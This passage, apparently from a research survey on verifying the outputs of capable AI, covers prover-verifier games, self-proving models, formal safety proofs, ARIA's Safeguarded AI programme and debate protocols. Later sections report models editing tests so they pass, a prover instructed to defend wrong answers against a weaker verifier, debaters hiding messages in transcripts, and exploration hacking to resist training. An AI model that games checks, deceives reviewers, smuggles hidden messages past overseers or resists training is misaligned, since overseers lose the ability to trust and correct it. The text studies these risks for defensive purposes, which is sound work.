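These methods could extend to other fields where experts can reliably label good and bad arguments. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a valid proof, whereas lawyers may disagree about whether a clause is acceptable. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, ranks learned verifiers below checks such as running code, because a learned verifier's soundness is "empirical rather than guaranteed".

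### A model trained to mislead

Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover's subtle mistakes could help train models that criticise other models' work. Training the prover to write wrong answers that look right poses little danger in grade-school maths, but a model trained the same way on software could learn to hide security flaws from the people who review its code.

In the 2024 experiment, a single network played both the helpful and sneaky provers, depending on its prompt. Anyone who obtained the helpful prover could therefore try to switch on the sneaky role by imitating the sneaky prompt, a request for a subtle flaw as a "study aid". Developers could reduce this risk by training a separate network for each role and releasing only the helpful one. That might also improve accuracy, since the researchers suspect that sharing a network made the helpful prover less accurate towards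 the end of each round.

People can also misuse a trained verifier. *Aletheia* (2026), which trains verifiers to choose the best of several pieces of code, warns that an adversary could exploit them to generate incorrect or unsafe code. Someone with a copy of a verifier could train a new prover against it until the verifier accepted the prover's false answers, as Kirchner and colleagues did in their soundness tests.

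## What can be gained when the verifier is a fixed program?

A new prover can learn to exploit a trained verifier's mistakes. An ordinary program can avoid this problem because people can analyse its code once and prove that it is sound, and the proof holds even against a prover that has read the code. However, somebody has to define a correct output precisely enough for a program to check it.

### Proving a greatest common divisor

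In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues train models to satisfy a verifier of this kind. A *self-proving model* answers a question. The verifier then queries the model about its answer, over one or more rounds, and accepts or rejects it. Since the verifier can ask random questions, the definition covers any problem in PSPACE.

Their experiment uses a much simpler problem, finding the largest whole number that divides two others. Suppose the model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53. As its proof, it sends two multipliers, 1 and −1. The verifier makes two checks:

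1. 53 divides both numbers. It does, since 212 = 4 × 53 and 159 = 3 × 53.
2. The multipliers produce the answer. They do, since 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The second check shows that no larger number divides both 212 and 159. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 53, so it can't be greater than 53. Suitable multipliers, called *Bézout coefficients*, exist for every pair of positive whole numbers.

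A wrong answer always fails at least one check. If the model outputs 51, the first check fails because 212 divided by 51 leaves a remainder of 8. If it outputs 1, which divides both numbers, the second check fails whatever multipliers it sends, because any sum of multiples of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The soundness error is therefore zero. The verifier does two multiplications, one addition and two divisions, and does not have to search for the answer.

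### Learning to prove as well as answer

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In *transcript learning*, developers run a program known to give valid proofs, record conversations in which the verifier accepts, and train the model to reproduce the program's side. For common divisors, that program is Euclid's algorithm, which divides one number by the other, then divides the previous divisor by the remainder, and repeats until nothing is left over. It divides 212 by 159 to get a remainder of 53, then stops because 53 divides 159 exactly.

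If no fast program can find proofs, developers can sometimes start with a proof and build a question to match. For instance, factoring p − 1 for a large prime p is hard, but developers can easily choose some factors, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. Amit and colleagues warn that a model trained on such examples may learn the quirks of how they were made instead of a general skill.

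In the other method, *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, the model writes its own answers and proofs. The developers run the verifier on each attempt and adjust the model only after a success. This requires no recorded proofs, but a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, so the researchers first trained theirs with some transcript learning.

They trained a small language model with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

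| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcripts | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcripts, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcripts that include Euclid's intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Proving an answer was much harder than finding it. Verifier feedback helped but was slow, taking four million training iterations compared with 100,000 for training on transcripts. (The paper gives the initial success rate of the model used in the verifier-feedback run as 40% in one place and 48% in another.) Including the intermediate steps helped most. The models also proved answers for pairs that needed more steps than their training examples had shown, so they had learned more than copying the first few steps.

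Amit and colleagues also prove that transcript learning succeeds under certain conditions. Their bound on the number of examples grows with the square of the proof's length. The theorem assumes that the training problem is smooth and has a single peak, which isn't true of real neural networks. There is no such theorem yet for verifier feedback.

### What the 96% does and doesn't cover

Soundness means the verifier will never accept a wrong divisor, whatever pair of numbers it receives and however the model was trained. The 96%, by contrast, is an average over one mix of questions, in which small numbers were as common as large ones. On a different mix the model might prove far fewer answers, which would leave the user with fewer usable ones, and somebody could choose questions on which it always fails.

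A rejection is less informative, because it doesn't show that the answer is wrong. The best model failed to prove 4% of answers, and most of these were correct (about 2.6% of all answers, against 1.4% that were wrong). With the model trained on plain transcripts, a user who kept only proved answers would discard almost two in five correct ones. After a rejection, she could ask again or use another method.

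Amit and colleagues say that developers have since widely adopted verifier feedback, under the name *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. This method usually provides a weaker guarantee, because in many such systems the checking program compares the model's final answer with an answer key. The program can reward the model during training, but it can't check answers to new questions that have no key. The divisor verifier needs no key, so a user can run it on every answer she receives.

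The main limitation is that each task needs its own verifier and, with the current methods, its own trained model. Amit and colleagues suggest that one general model might learn to satisfy many verifiers. Programmers had already built something close to a single verifier for many tasks.

### Small checkers for large proofs

In the 1990s, George Necula and Peter Lee developed *proof-carrying code*, which lets a computer safely run a program from an untrusted supplier. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own part of the memory. The supplier sends the program with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's computer works out from the program what the proof must establish, then checks each step of the proof. The supplier can use any method to find the proof, and may even be malicious. If somebody alters the program on the way,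 either the proof fails the check or the altered program still obeys the policy.

Proof assistants such as Lean extend this to any statement that people can write in the assistant's formal language. A small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel is small enough for people to inspect, though the proof and the software that found it may be enormous. The kernel's result also can't be changed by persuasive wording, unlike the judgments of the language models that accepted many invalid proofs written in ordinary prose.

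A formal proof also covers cases that tests miss. On many computers, a function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit number gives a wrong result for one input, −2,147,483,648, because 2,147,483,648 is one too large to store. A million random tests would miss this error more than 99.9% of the time. A proof that the function is always correct would fail, because it has to cover that input. David Dalrymple, who founded the UK research programme on such methods, argues in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that this coverage makes a kernel's feedback much harder for a model to exploit in training than a set of tests.

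The model can still exploit a poor specification. Suppose developers ask for a program that sorts a list but specify only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the kernel will accept a proof that it does. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to spot, but a similar one would be harder to spot in a specification for an operating system, which may run to thousands of lines.

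Formal verification has worked on real systems, but it has taken great effort. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had verified seL4, the core of an operating system. It had about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. In a later US defence research programme, hired attackers failed to break verified components, including seL4, on real machines such as a crewed helicopter. In *Safeguarded AI*, the UK programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann cites that result but notes that the effort of writing proofs has scaled poorly as systems grow.

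AI may reduce this effort. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write Lean proofs by reinforcement learning, and proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People still had to write the specifications by translating the problems into Lean by hand. Software is a harder test because programs are longer and their specifications are less settled. According to Ammann, AI agents can now write more code in an hour than a human team once produced in months, while methods of verifying that code have fallen behind.

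### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A sorting program has a short definition of success, but the safety of an AI system that runs a power grid depends on what happens in the grid. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose a way to extend formal proof to such systems. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
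- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which checks a proof that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

The proof can establish a probability instead of a certainty, such as a limit on the yearly risk of a blackout.

A heated tank shows how this can work. The specification says that its temperature must never exceed 100 degrees. In the world model, an AI controller moves the temperature halfway towards 80 degrees every minute, and outside disturbances then change it by at most 1 degree. The controller could run for years, so nobody can simulate every possible future. Instead, the prover supplies a short certificate: "the temperature is always at most 90". The verifier checks that

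1. the tank starts at 90 degrees or below;
2. if it is at 90 or below now, it will be at 90 or below in a minute (in the worst case, the controller takes it from 90 to 85 and a disturbance takes it to 86);
3. 90 is below the limit of 100.

These three checks cover every future the model allows. Finding certificates for a real grid may be extremely hard, and Ammann expects trained neural networks to supply many of them. As with the divisor, checking a certificate can take far less work than finding one, so the AI does the search and the checker stays small and trusted.

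In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the related but more sweeping proposal that powerful AI should run only with a proof that it meets human requirements, on hardware that won't run anything without such a proof. They argue that people need not understand the AI or follow its proofs, because even a superintelligent system can't prove a false theorem. They therefore consider proof the only reliable way to control systems much more capable than people. The argument holds only if people can state the theorem they need and the theorem's assumptions are true of the actual hardware.

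### A proof about the model of the world

The main objection is that the proof covers only the world model, so harm can still occur if the world behaves differently. Suppose a stuck valve adds 15 degrees a minute to the tank. Starting from 90 degrees, the tank reaches 100 after one minute and 105 after two. The verifier correctly accepted a valid certificate, but the model did not include disturbances that large.

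This can happen even in computing, where models are unusually precise. Proofs that software is correct normally assume that memory keeps what the program stores. In 2014, researchers showed that on many memory chips, repeatedly reading one row can flip bits in the rows beside it. The assumption was false for those chips, even though the proofs remained valid.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that the problem is much worse for the threats people fear most. To prove that an AI-designed molecule is harmless, for example, one would need a model of the human body far beyond current science and accurate measurements of the people the molecule might affect. Better AI would speed up the search for proofs but wouldn't supply those measurements.

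Proponents reply that a world model can be cautious without being complete. It can allow for a wide range of behaviour, including behaviour to which nobody can assign a probability. In the tank example, changing the certificate to "at most 100" covers disturbances of up to 10 degrees, since the controller takes the tank from 100 to 90 and the disturbance can bring it back to 100 at most. With larger disturbances, no certificate exists for this controller, so the verifier rejects the controller and somebody has to design a better one. The more behaviour the model allows for, the fewer useful systems will pass.

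They would also keep checking the model while the system runs. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor that compares observations with the model, and a backup controller that can take over. When the valve sticks, the first reading is 100 degrees, but the model allows at most 86, so the monitor can hand over to a backup that shuts off the heat. Engineers can try to prove in advance that the backup acts quickly enough.

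This is a good answer for tanks and probably for many power grids, where sensors measure what matters and there is time to react. It is much weaker if the harm is sudden, or if the model has no variable that would record it. If a capable AI's training rewards plans that do well in the model, the AI may also find plans that do well only because the model is wrong, and the proof doesn't cover those cases.

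Proponents can fairly add that every argument for safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that in a formal proof these are at least written down for others to challenge. They also accept much of the criticism. Ammann, who directs the UK programme, concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof can't be stronger than its specification and assumptions, and that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

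### The UK programme changes course

The largest attempt to build such a system has since moved away from modelling the physical world. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public research funder, launched its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as director. ARIA planned to develop tools for writing world models and proofs, train AI to use them, and demonstrate the results in safety-critical settings. It hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checked such proofs.

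By April 2025, nine teams were working on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one team that planned to use AI to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's power grid. The team said that grid operators had not adopted such AI control because it lacked safety guarantees.

In November 2025, ARIA stopped the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI and moved its £18 million budget into tools. Dalrymple explained that general models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA later cancelled the planned second phase of physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, but let existing projects finish. Ammann became director, and Dalrymple stayed on as technical adviser.

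Part of the explanation is political. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* says events had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't get the same capabilities without one. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 calls timely international agreement on gatekeepers "less likely" and turns to making society more resilient. Dalrymple, who is more pessimistic, says in an interview quoted in Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems probably won't arrive in time, and that the next best thing is to control and reduce the damage.

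The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, which other teams will then attack. The next deadline is 31 October 2026, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start, because a model of software can be much closer to the software itself than a model of a city or a human body can be to its subject. But success there would be little evidence about the harder cases that Dickson raised. Ammann plans to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

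### Proving which model produced an answer

Cryptographers use "proof" for another guarantee that is easy to confuse with these. A *cryptographic proof of computation*, such as one a cloud server can attach to outsourced work, shows only that somebody ran a particular program on a given input and got a given output.

The method can apply to a neural network because running one is just a vast amount of arithmetic. One approach descends from a protocol that Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published in 2008. It treats a computation as a series of layers, each calculated from the one before. The sum-check protocol turns a claim about the last layer into a claim about the previous one, and this repeats until the claim is about the input, which the verifier can check directly. Wang (2025) explains in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* that sum-check alone could require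 an infeasible amount of work from an honest prover for general computations, and that the layered version avoids this.

An AI developer would first publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a model's weights, the numbers set by training, and could then attach to each output a proof that a model with that fingerprint produced it. A hospital that pays for diagnoses from a large, audited model could check that the supplier hadn't substituted a cheaper one. A zero-knowledge proof would also let the supplier keep the weights secret.

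None of this shows that the diagnosis is right. Suppose a model says that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 51. Its developer can produce a valid cryptographic proof that the model gave that answer, but the verifier for common divisors would reject the answer. If a model has a hidden flaw or has learned to deceive, the cryptographic proof certifies that the flawed model ran correctly.

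Safety proofs and cryptographic proofs can work together. Ammann notes that a regulator who receives a safety proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system actually in use. A cryptographic proof could link the safety proof to that system, if producing it took little enough computation. In 2022, Woodcock and colleagues found that the prover's workload still limited general tools to fairly small computations. Rewinding would reduce that workload, as it roughly halved the prover's time in Guan and colleagues' comparison. But it requires the verifier to control the machine on which the prover runs, and a hospital that buys answers from an outside supplier doesn't control that machine.

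## What must be trusted in each design, and what if the verifier errs?

Every design's guarantee depends on at least one condition that the protocol itself doesn't check, such as control of the prover's machine. The table compares these conditions. A "liar" is a prover that argues for a false claim, and "any liar" includes one with unlimited computing power. The last column shows whether developers need questions with known answers to train the system.

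| Design | Provers | Needs an honest or opposed prover? | Verifier | What people must trust | Sound against | Type of guarantee | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | 2 | Yes, one that can find any flaw | Person | The judge and the contest | Any liar, if the opponent plays perfectly | At equilibrium | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | 2 | Yes, an honest challenger | Program that polls people | The challenger and the poll | Any liar | Worst case | No |
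| Prover-estimator debate | 2 | Yes, a well-trained estimator | Person | The judge and the training | Liars somewhat weaker than the estimator | Average, at equilibrium | No |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit | 2 | Yes, but a program could play this part | Person | The judge and the rule for combining subclaims | Any liar | Worst case | No |
| Proximity proofs | 1 | No | Program that questions people | Robustness and the written procedure | Any liar | Worst case | No |
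| Hashed list | 1 | No | Program that questions people | Robustness, the written procedure and the hash function | Liars of limited power | Worst case | No |
| Rewinding | 1 | No | Program that questions people | Robustness, the written procedure and control of the prover's state | Any liar without outside storage | Worst case | No |
| Prover-verifier games | 1 or 2 | No, but training needs a capable deceiver | Neural network | The training data and the training | Provers like those in training | At equilibrium | Yes |
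| Merlin-Arthur classifiers | 2 | Yes, an opposed one | Neural network | The data and Morgana's strength | Provers no better than Morgana | Average | Yes |
| Self-proving models | 1 | No | Fixed program | The definition of a correct answer | Any liar | Worst case | No, but example proofs help |
| World model with a proof checker | 1 | No | Fixed program | The specification and the world model | Any liar | Worst case, within the model | No |

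### Where the trust goes

A single-prover design doesn't need a contest between debaters, but developers must write out the whole procedure and know that it is robust. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* shows that this robustness condition is close to the paper's own limit on sensitive arguments. If changing a fraction ε of the answers can't change the output, the sensitivity is at most 1/ε, so a 1%-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most 100.

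Rewinding relies on an assumption about equipment instead of an unproved assumption about cryptography. Guan and colleagues suggest running the prover on trusted hardware or in a virtual machine, a simulated computer whose state the operator can save and restore. Engineers can inspect such a machine for places where the prover could retain information after a rewind.

Using a trained verifier means trusting the labels on its training examples. Both training aims that Hammond and Adam-Day consider, good average performance and good worst-case performance, need correct labels. If the people who labelled the examples shared a misconception, the verifier will learn it.

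Some of these conditions are easier to check than others. An engineer can examine a virtual machine or read a short specification. Checking whether two debaters really want to defeat each other requires some knowledge of their motives, and interactive proofs were supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. But a legal contract has no formal specification, so any design that handles one has to rely on human judgement somewhere.

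### Three kinds of error

People and models can misjudge a claim in different ways. *Random* errors, such as misreading a date, vary from one reviewer or attempt to the next. *Systematic* errors recur whenever the same sort of question comes up, often because reviewers share a belief or a gap in their knowledge. *Provoked* errors happen because the prover finds and exploits a weakness in the verifier.

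*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites earlier research showing different kinds of judge error. In a 2020 study by Saunders and colleagues, each judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Language models that act as judges show systematic errors, such as favouring an answer because of its length or position on the page, or because they wrote it themselves. In the human consultancy experiments of 2023, many judges went wrong because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

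Voting helps with random errors. Suppose three reviewers each have a 10% chance of misjudging a clause, independently of one another. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them are wrong or all three are:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

A majority vote of three reviewers lowers the error rate from 10% to 2.8%, and a vote of five lowers it to 0.9%. But if all the reviewers make the same mistakes on the same clauses, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, however many people vote. Real panels are probably somewhere in between. If every reviewer misjudges the same 2% of clauses and their remaining errors are independent, a panel of three is wrong 3.9% of the time, and no panel can get below 2%.

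A verifier's average error rate can be almost irrelevant when a model can provoke the errors. Suppose reviewers misjudge 10% of clauses because they don't understand a certain type of indemnity. A model that writes the contract can exploit this weakness by putting its one harmful term in a clause of that type. The reviewers' average error rate is still 10%, but they will nearly always miss the harmful term.

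### Which errors each design tolerates

In the theory of debate and of single-prover proofs, people's answers are correct by definition. A mistake that everyone shares therefore doesn't count as a mistake, and the protocol reproduces it in the output. Doubly-efficient debate handles disagreement well because its verifier polls many people, but polling more people only measures their beliefs more precisely.

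In debate with a sensitivity limit, having more judges decide each debate can make random errors rare, but it cannot correct an error that all the judges share. With a limit of 4 and five levels, exposing a false answer with 99% probability takes about 4,700 debates, and a single loss is supposed to show that Alice was wrong. If one judge with a 10% error rate decided each debate, an honest Alice would lose about 470 of them. A majority of 21 such judges, erring independently, would be wrong about 1.4 times in a million, so she would win all 4,700 debates more than 99% of the time. That would take about 99,000 human judgements instead of 4,700.

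Single-prover proofs for robust computations tolerate systematic errors better. The output stays correct as long as less than a fraction ε of people's answers are wrong, whatever the cause of the errors and wherever they fall. If ε is 1% and each reviewer has an independent 10% error rate, panels of three are wrong too often (2.8%), but panels of five are accurate enough (0.9%). Chen and colleagues also suggest rephrasing a question and asking it again. This should catch misunderstandings of the wording, but not a false belief that the reviewer holds however the question is worded.

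These protocols work less well when a reviewer answers the same question differently on different days, because a single mismatch makes the verifier reject an honest prover. Robustness also can't protect against a prover that raises the overall error rate, for instance by wording a whole contract confusingly.

Training a verifier against a deceptive prover is meant to reduce the errors a prover can provoke, and it can work for the tricks the prover discovers. Random mistakes in the labels matter less as the number of examples grows, but systematic ones don't average out, and the prover may learn to exploit them.

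A fixed program doesn't get tired or misread a date, but a prover that finds a gap in the program's specification can exploit it every time. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* notes that models trained to write software have often exploited such gaps, for example by editing the tests so that they always pass. In some cases, the models then behaved dishonestly in settings unrelated to coding. A verifier's mistake during training can therefore lead to dishonesty on other tasks, as well as rewarding a wrong answer.

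### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Most of the theory assumes that the verifier carries out each check correctly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Baotong Zhang, Dean Foster and João Sedoc, September 2026) drops this assumption. Its verifier is a person who questions one model about a fixed claim, has time for a limited number of checks, and sometimes gets a check wrong.

Let q be the highest probability that a check passes a false claim when the person carries it out correctly, and c the lowest probability that she does carry it out correctly. The analysis assumes the worst about her mistakes, namely that a bungled check always passes a false claim. The probability that a false claim passes is then at most

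q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after every check the claim passes. She rejects the claim as soon as it fails a check, and accepts it when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error rate she tolerates. Zhang and colleagues prove that she accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its replies to her questions.

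Suppose a model has multiplied two large tables of numbers, and the person wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product. She can use a well-known test that multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time, so q is 1/2. If she carries out the test correctly 99.15% of the time, q̄ is about 0.504 and each pass nearly doubles her score. The score is about 15 after four passes and exceeds the required 20 after the fifth.

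Zhang and colleagues compare this with multiplying the tables by hand. That would be an exact check, but they assume that a person making the same total effort gets the longer calculation right only 93.8% of the time. She might then accept a wrong product 6.2% of the time, which is above her limit. With five small tests, she would accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time. She would also accept a correct product at least 91.1% of the time, assuming that the model adequately answers 99% of her questions. The comparison depends on these reliability figures, which are illustrative rather than measured. If the long calculation were half as demanding, its error rate would fall to 3.4%, which is also within her limit.

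A reviewer can rely on this method if:

- each check has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model replies;
- she has a known minimum chance of carrying out the check correctly, whatever has happened in the conversation so far;
- an honest model has a known minimum chance of giving her what she needs;
- enough evidence can build up before she runs out of time or attention.

Extra checks make it harder for a false claim to get through, but they also give a true claim more chances to be rejected by mistake. The acceptable rate of accepting false claims therefore sets a minimum number of checks, and the acceptable rate of rejecting true claims sets a maximum. In one of the paper's examples, where the reviewer becomes slightly less reliable with each check, any number from 2 to 11 meets both limits. In other cases, no number of checks meets both.

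A conference schedule is one such case. Suppose it has to meet 100 requirements, such as not booking a speaker for two sessions at once, and the organiser picks one at random for each check. If she carries out 90% of checks correctly and only one requirement is broken, she needs 332 passed checks to reduce the risk of accepting the schedule to 5%. Going through the list twice would take only 200 checks and reduce the risk to 1%. Random checks save work only when a false claim has many faults, which is why the protocols for debate and single provers require low sensitivity or robustness. Random checking and going through the list twice would both probably reject a good schedule too, if a single mistake by the organiser could make it fail.

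The verifier may want to follow up on something suspicious instead of always checking at random. The guarantee still holds if she decides in advance how often to make a random check, though the evidence then builds up more slowly. If only half her checks are random, each pass counts for about half as much.

The condition on the reviewer's reliability is probably the hardest to meet. She must meet the minimum reliability on every check she might face, though her mistakes don't have to be independent. If she always gets time zones wrong, her chance of correctly checking a requirement that depends on them is zero, and a 95% average on other requirements doesn't help. She must also stay reliable when the model's replies are accurate but arranged to make the check hard to follow. The method handles random slips, but it covers systematic and provoked errors only if someone has already established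 how bad they can get.

### Tests with models in place of people

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which a weaker language model (the verifier) questions a stronger one (the prover) about multiple-choice questions from GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. They have no data on human reviewers. The table shows how often the prover kept its first answer and the verifier accepted it.

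| Questions | Prover | Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
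| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

On GPQA, the first two verifiers were much more likely to accept right answers than wrong ones. On the harder exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest the model may have lacked the knowledge to test difficult claims and questioned only the parts it partly understood.

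They also gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the right answers to the 198 GPQA questions and instructed it to defend wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 6.1% of these false answers. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 9.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The same verifier had accepted 15% of the prover's honest mistakes on GPQA, a larger share than of its deliberate lies. With only 47 honest mistakes, this difference could also be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that a strong model's honest mistakes tend to fall on questions that are also hard for the weaker model, whereas the lies covered every question, including easy ones. If so, knowledge gaps shared by the prover and verifier may be a bigger danger than deception for some reviews, at least while the deception is this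 simple.

None of these runs tests the theorem, because the verifier used no prescribed checks and kept no evidence score. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment with people that would compare one large check, small checks on evidence supplied in advance, and small checks on evidence the model supplies on request. The comparison would show whether splitting a review into small checks helps, and whether requesting evidence from the model helps further.

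### An honest debate with a second message

Even if the verifier makes no mistakes and reaches the right verdict, a debater may have used the debate for another purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (September 2026), by Rayne Holland, Liming Zhu and Jason Xue of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, studies debaters that win honestly while conveying something nobody asked about.

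In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, there may be many true arguments that it is, and a debater can choose the ones that also suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage. The judge reaches the right verdict about safety but may also come to believe the claim about maintenance, which no one has examined. Researchers can be selective in the same way. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* mentions a researcher who calculates hundreds of statistics about different groups and then analyses the most surprising one. The statistic can be accurate and still mislead people who don't know how she chose it.

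Holland and colleagues analyse this mathematically for doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, Alice reports the probability of a "yes" at each step, and a random draw turns it into an answer. Her figure can't be exact, so Bob challenges it only if it differs from his own estimate by more than a set threshold. For the steadiest computations in the earlier example (K = 1), that threshold is 1/300, or a third of a percentage point. Within that margin, Alice can shift every report slightly upwards to send one message or slightly downwards to send another.

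If the shift is less than 1/2,400, Alice's chance of winning provably stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the chance that the computation would output "yes".

A single shifted report reveals almost nothing, but the shifts are all in the same direction. Suppose the true probability at every step is 50%, and Alice reports about 50.04% to send one message and 49.96% to send the other. The resulting surplus or shortage of yeses grows in proportion to the number of steps, while chance variation grows only with the square root of that number. Someone who counted the yeses could guess her message correctly about 53% of the time after 10,000 steps, 80% after a million and 98% after six million.

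In general, the information disclosed grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T is the number of steps, until the transcript reveals the whole message. If the shift doubles, a quarter as many steps are enough. The theorem assumes that every step has a probability between 1% and 99%, since a nearly certain step leaves little room for a shift. It applies to the information in the transcript, whether or not the judge notices it. The readers who matter may be people or models that use the stored transcript later.

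A challenge from Bob can make the disclosure worse. Alice's honest estimate is an average of a fixed number of yes-or-no samples, so it can take only certain values. After a challenge, the verifier sees her exact figure and can usually use its distance from those values to infer which way she shifted her estimate.

### Checking for drift

Holland and colleagues propose letting Bob challenge a series of Alice's reports together, as well as single reports. He can do this if he thinks her reports have leaned in one direction over the last W steps. The verifier then polls people about every step in that window and averages the differences between their answers and Alice's figures. Averaging mostly cancels accidental errors in both directions but leaves a consistent lean. The smallest lean the check is guaranteed to catch is proportional to 1/√W, so quadrupling the window halves that minimum.

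If Alice shifts her reports enough for the check to catch it, she wins at most one debate in 150 against an honest Bob. She still wins at least 60% of the time when she doesn't shift her reports and her claim is true.

This adds to the verifier's work but not to the debaters' work at each step. For K = 1, catching a shift of 1/2,400 takes a window of 256 steps. If each of those steps depends on human judgement, settling the challenge takes about 11 billion judgements, compared with about 20 million for a challenge to one report. Both figures come from pessimistic bounds and neither is practical, but the ratio of more than 500 to one shows how much harder it is to check a pattern than a single claim. A smaller shift can still carry a message if the debate is long enough, so longer debates need longer windows.

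The check also catches only a consistent shift in one direction. Alice could shift her reports up on odd-numbered steps and down on even-numbered ones to send one message, and do the reverse to send the other. The average shift over the window would be close to zero, but a reader who knew the pattern could recover the message just as easily. Holland and colleagues say that their guarantee limits the strategy they studied and doesn't rule out hidden information in transcripts generally. The guarantee also depends on Bob objecting, which he has no reason to do if he wants the message to get through.

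Designs with a fixed checking program can leave the same kind of freedom. To prove that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53, a self-proving model can send the multipliers 1 and −1. It could also send 4 and −5, since 4 × 212 − 5 × 159 is also 53, and there are infinitely many other valid pairs. The choice of pair could carry a message without affecting whether the answer is correct. This is easy to prevent, because the program can accept only the smallest pair. A judge can't apply the same fix to an argument in ordinary language, which has no smallest or standard form.

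## Would these designs work on systems more capable than their overseers?

Researchers have mostly tested these designs on questions whose answers they already knew, so they could tell when a false answer got through. That check wouldn't be available for the hardest work of a system more capable than its overseers. Developers would have to rely on the theory, and on being able to train the system as the theory assumes.

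### Does training find the honest strategy?

A theorem about an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training will reach it, because training changes a model in small steps and may stop somewhere else. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) found only weak evidence that training would reach the right equilibrium in prover-estimator debate. A computer can quickly find the equilibria of Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table of moves and payoffs, but debate is far too large for that. Buhl and colleagues also suspect that training could take a very long time, because a model that knows something from experience may need an enormous argument to justify it step by step.

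The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* reduces this problem, because honesty is a dominant strategy for both players and a fixed program could play Bob. But this doesn't help if a model deliberately avoids trying some of its options.

Reinforcement learning strengthens strategies that earn a high reward, but only if the model tries them. A model that understood this could avoid a strategy to keep training from reinforcing it, which researchers call *exploration hacking*. Suppose Bob knows a type of counterargument that would expose many of Alice's false claims, but he uses it only once in ten million debates. If training lasts a million debates, there is about a 90% chance that he never uses it. His reward levels off, and developers conclude that he has learned all he can. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models built to resist reinforcement learning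 on chosen tasks could do so, although simple forms of this resistance were detectable.

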